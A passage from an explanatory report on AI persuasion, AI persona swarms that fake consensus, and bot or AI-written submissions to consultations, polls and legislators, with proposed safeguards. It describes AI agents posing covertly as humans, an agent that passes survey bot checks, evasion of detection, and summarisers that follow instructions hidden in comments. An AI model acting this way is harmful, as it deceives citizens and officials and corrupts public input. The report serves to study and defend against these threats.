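Speakers with a reputation risk losing it if they lie, because regular members remember who misled them. An operator running fifty personas can abandon a discredited one and keep using the rest. People who argue also usually expect that the other side could change its mind, but an agent instructed to defend a position can concede a point and then argue the same thing in the next thread. Someone who spends an evening answering it could have spent that time trying to persuade a real opponent, though other readers may still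 learn from the exchange.

People often don't check arguments even when they could. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) found a correlation of only 0.05 between the accuracy of persuaders' claims and whether their conversation partners felt that they had "lied or made things up". Readers who can't judge the claims have to rely on what they know about the speaker.

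None of this is a reason to ignore AI arguments. A labelled agent can contribute an argument without counting as another resident or witness.

### How a swarm would fake agreement

*Synthetic consensus* is the appearance of agreement among many people, created by coordinated machine accounts. In a January 2026 paper in *Science*, Schroeder and colleagues describe how a swarm of AI personas might produce it. The agents first map a social network to find communities open to a message. Each persona has its own history and writes in the local style. The personas introduce the same idea in different words, including in groups that normally disagree, and like each other's posts. They watch which versions get a response and spread those until real people start repeating them.

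The Max Planck Society's *AI "swarms" could quietly threaten democracy* summarises the main danger as the illusion that "everyone is saying this". Fact-checking is a poor defence against this illusion because it tests individual claims, while the deception is in how many people seem to be making them. Fifty invented residents can each write something true, or something nobody can check, such as that they cross a particular junction every day.

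| Step | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| One operator runs many accounts with AI-written posts | Observed in real operations, such as the fox8 botnet |
| AI personas win acceptance in a community | Observed in the Zurich experiment, where a researcher reviewed every comment |
| Agents coordinate and adapt with little human help | The components exist, but nobody has shown such networks in wide use |
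| Readers believe the agreement and change their views | Experiments with small groups or a few comments, but not with a hidden swarm |
| A community's norms or an election result change | Forecast |

Simulations suggest what may happen at the fourth step. In *LLM Agents Make Collective Belief Dynamics Programmable* (2026), 80 AI agents argued against the majority view among 200 simulated people for 50 rounds. Many simulated people switched sides on capitalism. On feminism, the agents mostly moved supporters to a neutral position. But language models can only imitate how people respond to pressure, and few real discussions are likely to have two agents for every five people.

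Schroeder and colleagues say that these harms depend on how platforms and governments act. They want platforms to search continuously for suspicious coordination, with public audits, and to stop paying for engagement that swarms produce. Users could turn on an "AI shield" that labels or hides posts with a high swarm score. The shield would wrongly flag some human posts, and Schroeder and colleagues warn that swarms could report their opponents to get their posts hidden.

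They also propose an AI Influence Observatory, a network of academic groups, charities and international bodies that would agree on standards of evidence and publish verified reports of incidents. Regulators could use these reports in their own cases. The observatory could help fill the gaps in the table if platforms gave it enough data, but it wouldn't block accounts itself.

### How persuasive is AI in a conversation?

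In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) ran experiments with 76,977 British adults, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after talking with a model, for nine minutes on average. The models moved them by an average of 9.4 points compared with a control group. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move people by 15.9 points, or by 26.5 points among those who initially disagreed. With that combination, the AI made about 22 checkable claims per conversation, and 30% were inaccurate.

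Tailoring the argument to the person added less than half a point, which fits the Zurich finding that guessing users' personal details made hardly any difference. Someone running covert accounts also doesn't need a large company's best model, because choosing the best of several possible replies raised the effect of a small open-weight model from about 6 points to 9, roughly level with a version of GPT-4o.

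Many forum readers never reply, so they are more like the participants who read a 200-word message instead of having a conversation. Conversations were 41% to 52% more persuasive than these messages, which implies that the messages still shifted participants' views by about 7 points.

In later experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, AI beat elite debaters, including four world champions, by 4.6 points. The debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half, while the AI sent 294 words almost instantly. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it only tied with debaters who had since received about eight hours of coaching. A hidden agent would have to accept roughly these limits, because a 294-word reply within a second would reveal that it was a machine. The limits would make it less persuasive, but it could still argue about as well as a coached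 elite debater, in thousands of threads at once.

Among people the researchers contacted again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

AI can also get people to act. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) asked participants to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. A conversation with an AI raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one study and 19.7 in another. The increase was concentrated among people who already supported the cause. This may be easier for an operator to exploit than changing minds, since a petition only needs existing supporters to sign.

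All these researchers paid people to complete the conversations. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested persuasion during ordinary chatbot use. They built a chatbot and recruited 3,160 American voters to use it. After four normal weeks, the chatbot began arguing against some users' views on universal basic income (regular payments to everyone) whenever the subject came up naturally. Another group used an unmodified chatbot for the same eight weeks and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

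The open conversation shifted people's views by about half a point on a five-point scale, compared with 0.05 points for eight weeks of covert arguments. The chatbot brought up basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the users it was meant to persuade never saw the subject mentioned, even after the researchers added features to steer people towards economics.

That shortage of openings is a much bigger problem for a company that secretly wants its assistant to campaign than for a fake member of a political forum, where people come to argue about politics. But forum bots may also struggle to persuade. Users whose habits gave the chatbot more openings had over twice as many persuasive conversations, yet their views shifted no more than other users' did. This suggests that passing remarks do little, however often people see them.

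### Do people follow an apparent majority?

If people adopt whatever view seems common, a swarm of AI agents could sway them without winning arguments. Comments are a good place to make a view seem common. According to *Ideological differences in engagement in public debate on Twitter* (2020), earlier studies found that comments under news articles affect readers' idea of public opinion more than like and dislike counts do.

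Donati and Song (2026), in *The Influence of the Vocal Few*, tested how a few comments affect readers. They showed 3,868 Americans three posts from a racial justice organisation. Each participant saw either no comments, two supportive comments or two opposing comments under each post. The opposing comments made attitudes less favourable to the organisation's position and cut the share willing to donate to it from 73% to about 68%. Supportive comments had little effect.

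The next table compares this result with those of Velez and colleagues in standard deviations, which express an effect relative to how much people's answers normally vary.

| What people saw | Change in attitude (standard deviations) |
|---|---|
| One openly persuasive AI conversation | 0.36 |
| Two opposing comments under each of three posts | 0.12 |
| Eight weeks of covert arguments from a chatbot | 0.03 |

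The comparison is rough because the topics differ, and Donati and Song asked people immediately after they read the comments. Still, six short comments had a larger measured effect than eight weeks with the covert chatbot. Real people wrote the comments, but an agent could easily write similar ones. It is less clear that the readers were following a majority. Opposing comments made both Democrats and Republicans less willing to donate. They also changed what Democrats thought other people believed, but had no clear effect on what Republicans or independents thought others believed. Some readers may instead have found the comments convincing.

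In a separate experiment on about a million Facebook users, opposing comments increased reactions, comments and shares from 20 to about 29 per 100,000 people. Most of the extra activity supported the organisation. The hostile comments therefore drew real people into responding, which raises a platform's engagement figures whether a person or a machine wrote the comments.

Two experiments tested conformity with AI more directly. In *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026), mixed groups of people and AI agents spent 40 rounds working towards a shared description of an abstract shape. When an eighth of the members were agents, the groups agreed slightly more than all-human groups and used people's images, such as a rabbit. When a third were agents, agreement fell by 23%, though the agents already supplied 61% of the final words. When three-quarters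 were agents, agreement recovered, but the groups settled on the agents' geometric terms, such as "triangle". People at first resisted wording from partners they thought were AIs, then adopted it as it became the norm.

People have little at stake in the name of a shape, so they would probably hold out longer over abortion or taxes. But the agents didn't need to coordinate, because their shared training made them sound alike from the start. If many unconnected people let similar models write their comments, a discussion could drift towards the points those models tend to make without any operator planning it.

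*When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* (2025) found that people changed their attitudes more after watching an AI in the same position as themselves accept an argument. Adding another AI that wasn't persuaded did not have this effect. An operator could exploit this by having one persona publicly persuade another.

A cruder attempt to influence a real community was less successful. In *A field experiment of social influence and behavioral contagion with bots*, Oda, Makovi and colleagues (2026) gave Reddit users small awards from either an account that appeared human or a declared bot. Across 2,442 cases, the awards did not make people post more, and when the bot said it had picked the winner by lottery, people posted less. Recipients were more likely to reply privately to the account that appeared human than to the declared bot. This gives operators a practical reason to hide that an account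 is a bot, even if its influence turns out to be weak.

### The sceptics' case

Evidence from past influence operations is less alarming than the experiments. Schroeder and colleagues acknowledge that 1% of users saw 70% of the content in the Internet Research Agency's 2016 Twitter campaign, and that researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. They add that the agency also wanted to spread distrust, which those measurements might miss.

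Earlier alarms about bots were also exaggerated, since many relied on Botometer scores that nobody had checked by hand. Covert persuasion also competes with everything else people read. Velez and colleagues found an effect about as large as the effect of campaign advertisements on how much people like a candidate, which political scientists consider small.

Newer operations are hard to judge because public reports often count accounts but not readers. X's figures on the Chinese bot accounts it found in August, for example, don't show how many people read those accounts' posts against AI. Human readership can also be the wrong measure. The pro-Kremlin "Pravda" network copies articles across hundreds of websites that few people visit. Schroeder and colleagues think it is mainly meant for the programs that collect training text for language models, which might then repeat its claims to people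 who have never heard of the network.

As agents get cheaper and better, some of the sceptics' arguments weaken more than others. More posts won't necessarily reach more people. If 1% of users follow the accounts that spread propaganda, posting ten times as much mostly gives that same 1% more to read. The important change is that agents can join communities that already have an audience and reply to people there, as the Zurich accounts did.

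If a covert operation persuaded one in a hundred of the people it reached, then in an election with a million voters it would gain 500 votes by reaching 5% of them and 5,000 by reaching half. A gain of 5,000 votes could decide a close election, but there is no public evidence that a covert operation has held the attention of half the voters. One in a hundred is also a generous assumption, since Velez and colleagues estimated a change of about one percentage point in support for a basic income proposal, with a margin of error that included zero.

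The sceptics' case is therefore fairly strong for national elections but weaker for small communities. A swarm of AI agents can reach every member of a 2,000-person forum, and it can change the count in a poll or consultation without persuading anyone.

### What suspicion does to real people

Once people know that bots can pass as human, they may doubt real participants, sometimes by honest mistake. In the study of bots in social networks described above, 51% of participants who had a bot in their network noticed one, but so did 22% of the control group. If the control group had no bots, those 22% mistook a person for a bot.

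Calling someone a bot is also a way to dismiss them. *You are a Bot!* (Assenmacher, Fröhling and Wagner, 2023) examined such accusations on Twitter from 2007 onwards. According to *When Does the Public Become Suspicious of Bots?* (Elmas, 2026), the study found that people increasingly used the accusation to discredit and dehumanise others in political arguments. The accusation is easy to make but hard to answer, because a bot would also deny being one.

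Elmas studied a more private form of suspicion, using records of 1.18 million checks that members of the public ran on Botometer between September 2020 and June 2023. They mostly checked established accounts. The typical checked account was nearly four years old, twice the age of a typical active account, and had almost four times as many followers. The people most likely to be suspected were therefore those who took an active part in discussions.

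The suspicion had some basis, since accounts that several people checked had higher bot scores and Twitter was more likely to suspend them. But users who labelled an account after checking it chose "human" in 62% of 5,710 responses. Some of those users were probably defending their own accounts, so the share of mistaken suspicions could be lower.

Labels can shift suspicion as well as reduce it. Elmas describes an experiment by Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan in which labelling some content as AI-generated made it seem less authentic and unlabelled content nearby seem more authentic.

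General distrust also helps people who have done something wrong. A politician caught on a real recording can say AI made it, an advantage often called the "liar's dividend". Written testimony is even easier to dismiss. If half the stories of abuse in a thread were invented and readers couldn't tell which, they would have reason to give every story, including the true ones, about half its normal weight. Schroeder and colleagues suggest that some operators may even want to be caught, because being exposed spreads as much confusion as going undetected.

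People who no longer trust a public forum may move to private groups. Schroeder and colleagues say this is already happening, and that private groups can be safer and have clearer norms. But their members meet fewer people who disagree with them. People who stay on public platforms may pay more attention to celebrities and officials, whose identities they can be sure of, than to ordinary participants.

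It is unclear how many people leave discussions because of bots, and what people say they will do is a poor guide. Users of the covertly persuasive chatbot rated it as more biased and said they were less willing to keep using it, but they sent about as many messages as everyone else. They were paid to have at least ten conversations a week, which may have kept them using it.

If people do leave, the bots have more influence over those who remain. In a forum with 1,000 people and 100 bots, 9% of the accounts are bots. If half the people move to a private group and the bots stay, the share rises to 17%.

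## How exposed is the public input that AI governance relies on?

Governments consult the public on AI in the same ways they do on tobacco or air pollution. In July 2026, for example, the US Federal Trade Commission invited written comments on a proposed policy about political bias in chatbots, according to PYMNTS's *FTC Seeks Comments On Alleged Political Bias in AI Chatbots* (2026). Legislators also read letters from voters and look at opinion polls. Some public bodies hold online deliberations, in which people discuss a question and rate each other's proposals. Others hold citizens' assemblies, in which residents chosen by lottery study a question and make recommendations.

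| Channel | Usual identity check | What a fake participant could gain |
|---|---|---|
| Written consultation | A name and an email address, sometimes neither | An apparent majority, and hours of officials' time |
| Letter to a legislator | A name and a local address, which staff rarely verify | Apparent pressure from voters |
| Online opinion poll | A survey panel account and questions that test attention | A shift in the published result, and the fee for taking part |
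| Online deliberation | An account, sometimes with an invitation | Influence over which proposals seem widely shared |
| Citizens' assembly | An invitation by lottery, then attendance in person | Very little, because nobody can volunteer for a seat |

Most documented fakes concern subjects other than AI, but they are relevant because consultations on AI use the same kinds of comment forms, inboxes and survey panels.

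### Comments that nobody wrote, or that somebody else did

The largest known case of fake public comments didn't require AI. In 2017 the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) asked for public comments on repealing net neutrality, the rules that stopped internet providers from blocking or slowing websites. The New York attorney general later found that nearly 18 million of the more than 22 million comments were fake (Arbel, 2021).

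A campaign funded by the broadband industry produced 8.5 million fake comments to the FCC on net neutrality. It hired firms to recruit consumers with prizes such as gift cards, but nearly all of them made up the responses, according to Common Dreams (2021). The campaign cost $4.2 million, or about 49 cents per fake comment. The attorney general found no evidence that the internet providers knew about the fraud, and the other side had fake comments too, according to Today's General Counsel's *AG Report* (2021). The Daily Beast's *The FCC Got 22 Million Comments on Net Neutrality* reports that one college student apparently submitted about 7.7 million comments.

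Officials can often recognise a mass campaign because its letters repeat the same wording. *Deepfake Bot Submissions to Federal Public Comment Websites* (Weiss, 2019) showed that a language model could remove this clue. Weiss used GPT-2 to write 1,001 different comments on a proposed change to Medicaid, the American health insurance programme for people on low incomes. He submitted them to a federal website, where they made up 55% of all the comments on the proposal before he withdrew them.

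Weiss also showed 26 comments to 108 people who had passed a test in spotting bot text. They were right 49% of the time, about the same as guessing, according to Nextgov's *How AI-powered bots could drive the conversation on pending federal regs* (2019). In a December 2019 mailing-list message, Weiss cautioned that he had filtered the model's output and that some of the raw text would not have passed as human. But the whole attack took him about a week, and current models would need much less filtering.

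Fake responses would have reversed the result of a 2023 British consultation on smoking and vaping if officials had missed them. The health department judged that bots had sent 90,835 of the 118,756 responses, according to the University of Bath's *Study documents attempt at large-scale bot interference in a public health consultation* (2026). With the bots included, 81.3% of respondents would have seemed to oppose restrictions on disposable vapes, but 79.6% of the remaining respondents supported restrictions.

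These bots were crude. Bot Mutiny's *UK Disposable Vapes Consultation* (2026) reports that they only ticked boxes and nearly all answered just three questions. The department said such responses often came at high speed from a few internet addresses. The Guardian called them AI bots, but the researchers, Nason Maani and Anna Gilmore, did not establish what software sent the responses or who was responsible.

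A more careful operator would have needed far fewer fake responses. If all 27,921 genuine respondents answered the question about vapes, about 16,500 well-disguised fake opponents would have been enough for a tie.

Forgers can also use the names of real people. In June 2025, the air quality agency for the Los Angeles area was deciding whether to charge fees on new gas furnaces and water heaters. It usually receives a handful of comments on a proposal, but this time more than 20,000 opposing emails arrived through CiviClick, which advertises an AI-powered advocacy platform. The board rejected the proposal seven to five. When the agency asked a small sample of the supposed senders whether they had written or authorised the emails, five replied, and three said they knew nothing about them.

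The headline of Government Technology's *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision* is stronger than this evidence supports. Nobody has established how the campaign used AI. Even if the five people who replied were a random sample, the true share of forged emails could be from about 15% to 95%. Matt Klink, the consultant behind the campaign, says it let residents easily voice their own concerns. A federal prosecutor had also pressured the board by threatening to challenge any ban or penalty on gas appliances. Agency insiders think the emails almost certainly influenced the vote, which is plausible because one changed vote would have produced a tie.

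The evidence of forgery is firmer in the San Francisco Bay Area, where the local air agency was considering pollution rules. The Chronicle newspaper confirmed that at least 10 emails were sent in people's names without their consent, according to the Sierra Club's *California lawmakers urge Attorney General to investigate AI astroturf campaign* (2026). CleanTechnica (2026) reports that an industry coalition ran the campaign through another AI-powered platform, Speak4. The confirmed forgeries don't show how many of the other emails were genuine.

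### When real people send a company's words

In 2026 the tobacco company Philip Morris put up posters in European tobacco shops with the slogan "Your Voice Your Choice" and a code for customers to scan. The code led to a tool that asked a few questions, wrote a first-person response, and let customers send it to the European Commission's consultation on tobacco rules.

Dutch journalists ran about 65,000 responses from 15 countries through Pangram, the text detector that did best in the tests described earlier. It classified about 30% of all the responses and 71% of the responses from the Netherlands as AI-written, according to DutchNews' *Philip Morris used AI to generate public opposition to EU rules*. Some respondents had probably used a chatbot on their own, so the flagged responses probably include some that Philip Morris didn't generate.

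Most of the senders in this case were real people, so a personhood credential would not have stopped them. It is less clear whether the opinions they sent were their own. According to the National Committee Against Smoking's *Philip Morris used AI to flood the European tobacco consultation* (2026), only one of the eleven "important aspects" users could choose supported stricter rules, and in at least 50 cases the tool added arguments the user had not selected. Philip Morris called the campaign "a legitimate contribution" to the democratic process and denied steering the responses, which is hard to reconcile with the added arguments.

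### Letters and polls

Legislators' offices seem to have trouble recognising AI letters too. In 2020 the political scientists Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner had students write letters on six issues, including gun control and taxes, and used these to train GPT-3 to write more. They then sent about 35,000 emails, some by students and some by GPT-3, to more than 7,000 state legislators. If offices had recognised the AI letters, they should have answered far fewer of them. Brookings reports that the reply rates differed by only about two percentage points overall, and not at all on three of the issues.

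A reply shows that somebody spent time on a letter, or at least let it through, but not that it changed the legislator's mind.

Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built an AI agent that answers opinion polls as an invented person, keeping to that person's background and remembering its earlier answers. The agent passed 99.8% of the standard questions that researchers use to catch bots and careless respondents.

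The number of such agents needed to change a poll's result depends on how the poll finds its respondents. Suppose 1,000 people answer a poll on whether to pause AI development, and 51% say yes. If anyone with the link can take part, 21 fake "no" answers would reverse the majority. If the pollster instead draws 1,000 people at random from a panel with 100,000 real members, the operator needs about 2,000 fake accounts in the panel to expect the same effect.

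Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) reply that Westwood and others overstate the danger by treating different risks as one. The journal that published Westwood's paper rejected their reply, and one of these researchers works for the survey company Prolific. Another analysis, with two authors from Prolific, found that AI agents are not yet filling survey panels, and an outside researcher called it "rigorous", according to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*.

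An older investigation supports this. Litman, a researcher quoted in the Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*, found that many apparent bots were people abroad who spoke little English and wanted the survey fees. Westwood has shown what an agent can do, but the evidence from panels suggests that few people are using agents this way so far. However, most survey cheats want money, and someone who wanted to change the result of a poll on AI policy would have a different motive and could afford better tools.

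### What people have faked in the debate about AI

The documented cases about AI policy come mainly from social media and publicity campaigns. For example, the Chinese operation that posed as ordinary Americans claimed that data centres were raising household electricity bills. Most of its posts got little or no visible response, according to OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026). OpenAI needs data centres and has an interest in linking opposition to them with China, but it acknowledges in the report that the operators exploited concerns real people already had.

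Other fake accounts have supported the industry. Model Republic's *Hundreds of fake accounts defended Jensen Huang and attacked lawmakers* describes a network that promoted the chip maker Nvidia and its chief executive, and attacked limits on chip exports. Model Republic, which belongs to an AI industry watchdog, traced the network to an Israeli influence operation that says it has closed. The accounts' praise for Nvidia does not prove that Nvidia hired them.

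In April 2026, the advocacy group Encode received a request for comment on a Tennessee AI bill from Michael Chen, a reporter who almost certainly did not exist, according to Model Republic's *The reporters at this news site are AI bots*. The AI detector Pangram classified 69% of the 94 articles on Chen's news site as fully AI-written and another 28% as partly AI-written. Model Republic linked the site to a consultancy that works for Leading the Future, an industry-backed group that spends money on elections. Leading the Future said a contractor had used the site without its knowledge and that it had ended the contract.

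Two journalists also linked its sister organisation, Build American AI, to two X accounts, according to Obsolete, a newsletter critical of the industry. One account mocked people who fear AI, and the other posted violent messages and appeared to belong to someone with that fear. If the journalists are right, the second account could have made real people who fear AI look dangerous.

Some apparent public support comes from real people reached through paid promotion. Build American AI says it has over 500,000 "grassroots" supporters, and Transformer's *How to buy an AI ‘grassroots’ movement* reports that the group spent $500,000 to $600,000 on advertisements to sign them up, or about a dollar each. According to Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?*, more than 80 influencers have also probably taken money to share mostly pro-industry articles,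 usually without disclosing it.

None of these cases involves fake submissions to a formal consultation on AI. In the closest one, a real, named person who heads a non-profit with ties to a political consultancy commented on the US government's AI Action Plan, according to Transformer's *The tech non-profit sending most of its money to the consultancy*. An identity check would have found nothing wrong, and only a rule requiring commenters to declare their funders and clients would have told officials more.

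It is therefore an inference that operators will do to AI consultations what others did to those on vaping and net neutrality. But the motive exists. AI companies and their leaders gave more than $180 million to political groups before the 2026 midterm elections, according to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026). The broadband industry's net neutrality campaign cost about 2% of that. Many people on every side of the AI debate also know how to run language agents, and foreign governments want to influence the rules.

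AI consultations may also be easy to dominate because many are technical. In the EU, 97% of comparable consultations attract fewer than 1,000 responses, so 500 plausible letters could look like a majority and still be too few to raise suspicion.

But companies that can legally and openly spend $180 million and get meetings with ministers have less need to forge letters. They would also lose a lot if caught, more than contractors or anonymous supporters would.

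### If consultations are not votes, does the count matter?

Officials are supposed to consider the reasons people give, not how many people give them, so copies of an argument should not add to its weight. Marcum and Paine (2026), who both used to read and answer public comments in federal jobs, point out in *How Many Comments is a Lot?* that US law does not require agencies to take the volume of comments into account.

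Politicians and journalists use comment totals, although a consultation shouldn't depend on them. Until September 2026, anyone who attached a file to a comment on the main US comment website could declare that it represented up to 999,999 people, and the site added that number to its public count. Marcum and Haddad (2026) tested this in *GSA Closed the Comment Count Loophole on Regulations.gov*, and one count rose from 310 to over a million by the next day. Reporters had cited 500,000 comments on a proposed rule about government grants, when the true number was about 164,000.

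Even without bots, people who choose to answer a consultation are not a representative sample of the public. The British government's summary of its vaping consultation, *Creating a smokefree generation and tackling youth vaping*, begins by reporting what "the large majority of responses" supported. While the consultation was still open, Drink and Drugs News' *Majority of public behind ‘smokefree generation’ plans, says government* had already described the respondents as the public. In the net neutrality case, the attorney general concluded that many of the fake comments had provided "cover" for a repeal that the FCC's chairman already wanted.

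Fake comments also take up officials' time. Reading 20,000 emails at three minutes each takes 1,000 hours, or about half a working year. Software can group identical emails, but somebody has to check whether 20,000 differently worded ones contain a new argument.

Invented testimony is a problem even for an official who ignores how many comments arrive. If a commenter writes that a proposed AI rule would close their small company, the comment is useful evidence only if the company exists.

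### Reading arguments and measuring opinion separately

A government could keep its comment form for arguments and evidence, and measure public opinion with a random sample. A poll of 1,000 randomly chosen adults has a margin of error of about three percentage points, so it is a much better guide to national opinion than 118,756 responses from whoever chose to reply. If the organisers draw names from a population register or a list of addresses, an operator cannot enter the sample by creating accounts. Some people will refuse, and those who care about AI may be more likely to accept, so the organisers need to compare the respondents with the population and correct for differences. Someone who accepts could still let a chatbot answer, but that would affect only one response.

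Meeting in person offers stronger protection, because a language agent cannot attend. Members of a citizens' assembly can also question experts and change their minds, which a poll does not allow. But assemblies are expensive and small, and people with children or shift work may be unable to attend unless the organisers pay them and provide childcare. The organisers also choose the experts and the question, so a funder with an interest in AI could influence the result even if every member is a real person.

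Verified registers are harder to apply to open consultations. Checking that a name and address belong to a real person would not have caught the Bay Area forgeries, which used real people's names. To detect such forgeries, the agency has to contact the supposed senders independently, for instance by post, and get enough replies to draw a conclusion. Nader Afzalan, a planning technology specialist quoted in Planning Magazine, wants checks to also establish "who you are and what type of community you're representing". That would help a city council that wants to hear from one neighbourhood, but it would be a bad condition for commenting on AI rules, because an employee who knows about a safety problem at an AI company may be willing to describe it only anonymously. Officials can investigate the claim in an anonymous comment without counting the comment as a vote.

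If officials published how they check for bots, outsiders could judge whether they had removed bots or inconvenient opinions. The British health department has not disclosed its detection methods, and it refused to give Maani and Gilmore the technical data, so they could not verify its classification. Full disclosure would help the next bot operator evade detection, but the department could still publish results with and without the suspicious responses, explain in general terms why it excluded them, and let an independent auditor examine the details in confidence.

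Members of the public can help with some of the checking. In 2017 the New York attorney general published a page where people could search for their names among the net neutrality comments and report misuse, as Pullen (2017) describes. *Was an AI-generated public comment filed in your name?* does the same for the Southern California emails. These pages can expose stolen names but not invented ones, which have no owner to report them.

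Officials can still accept comments that people wrote with AI. A public body could offer its own tool to people who find formal writing difficult, provided the tool names its operator, presents arguments on all sides and never adds a point the user didn't make. Philip Morris's tool named its operator only in small print, didn't present all sides and added points users hadn't made.

AI can also help a group deliberate. Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine takes people's written opinions, drafts statements that the whole group might accept, and revises them after participants rank and criticise them. People won't mistake an AI for another citizen if they all know about it and it has no vote. It can still leave out a minority's objection or follow instructions hidden in a comment, as the AI bot detectors did. Organisers should therefore publish the original contributions beside the summary and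 ask participants whether it represents what they said.
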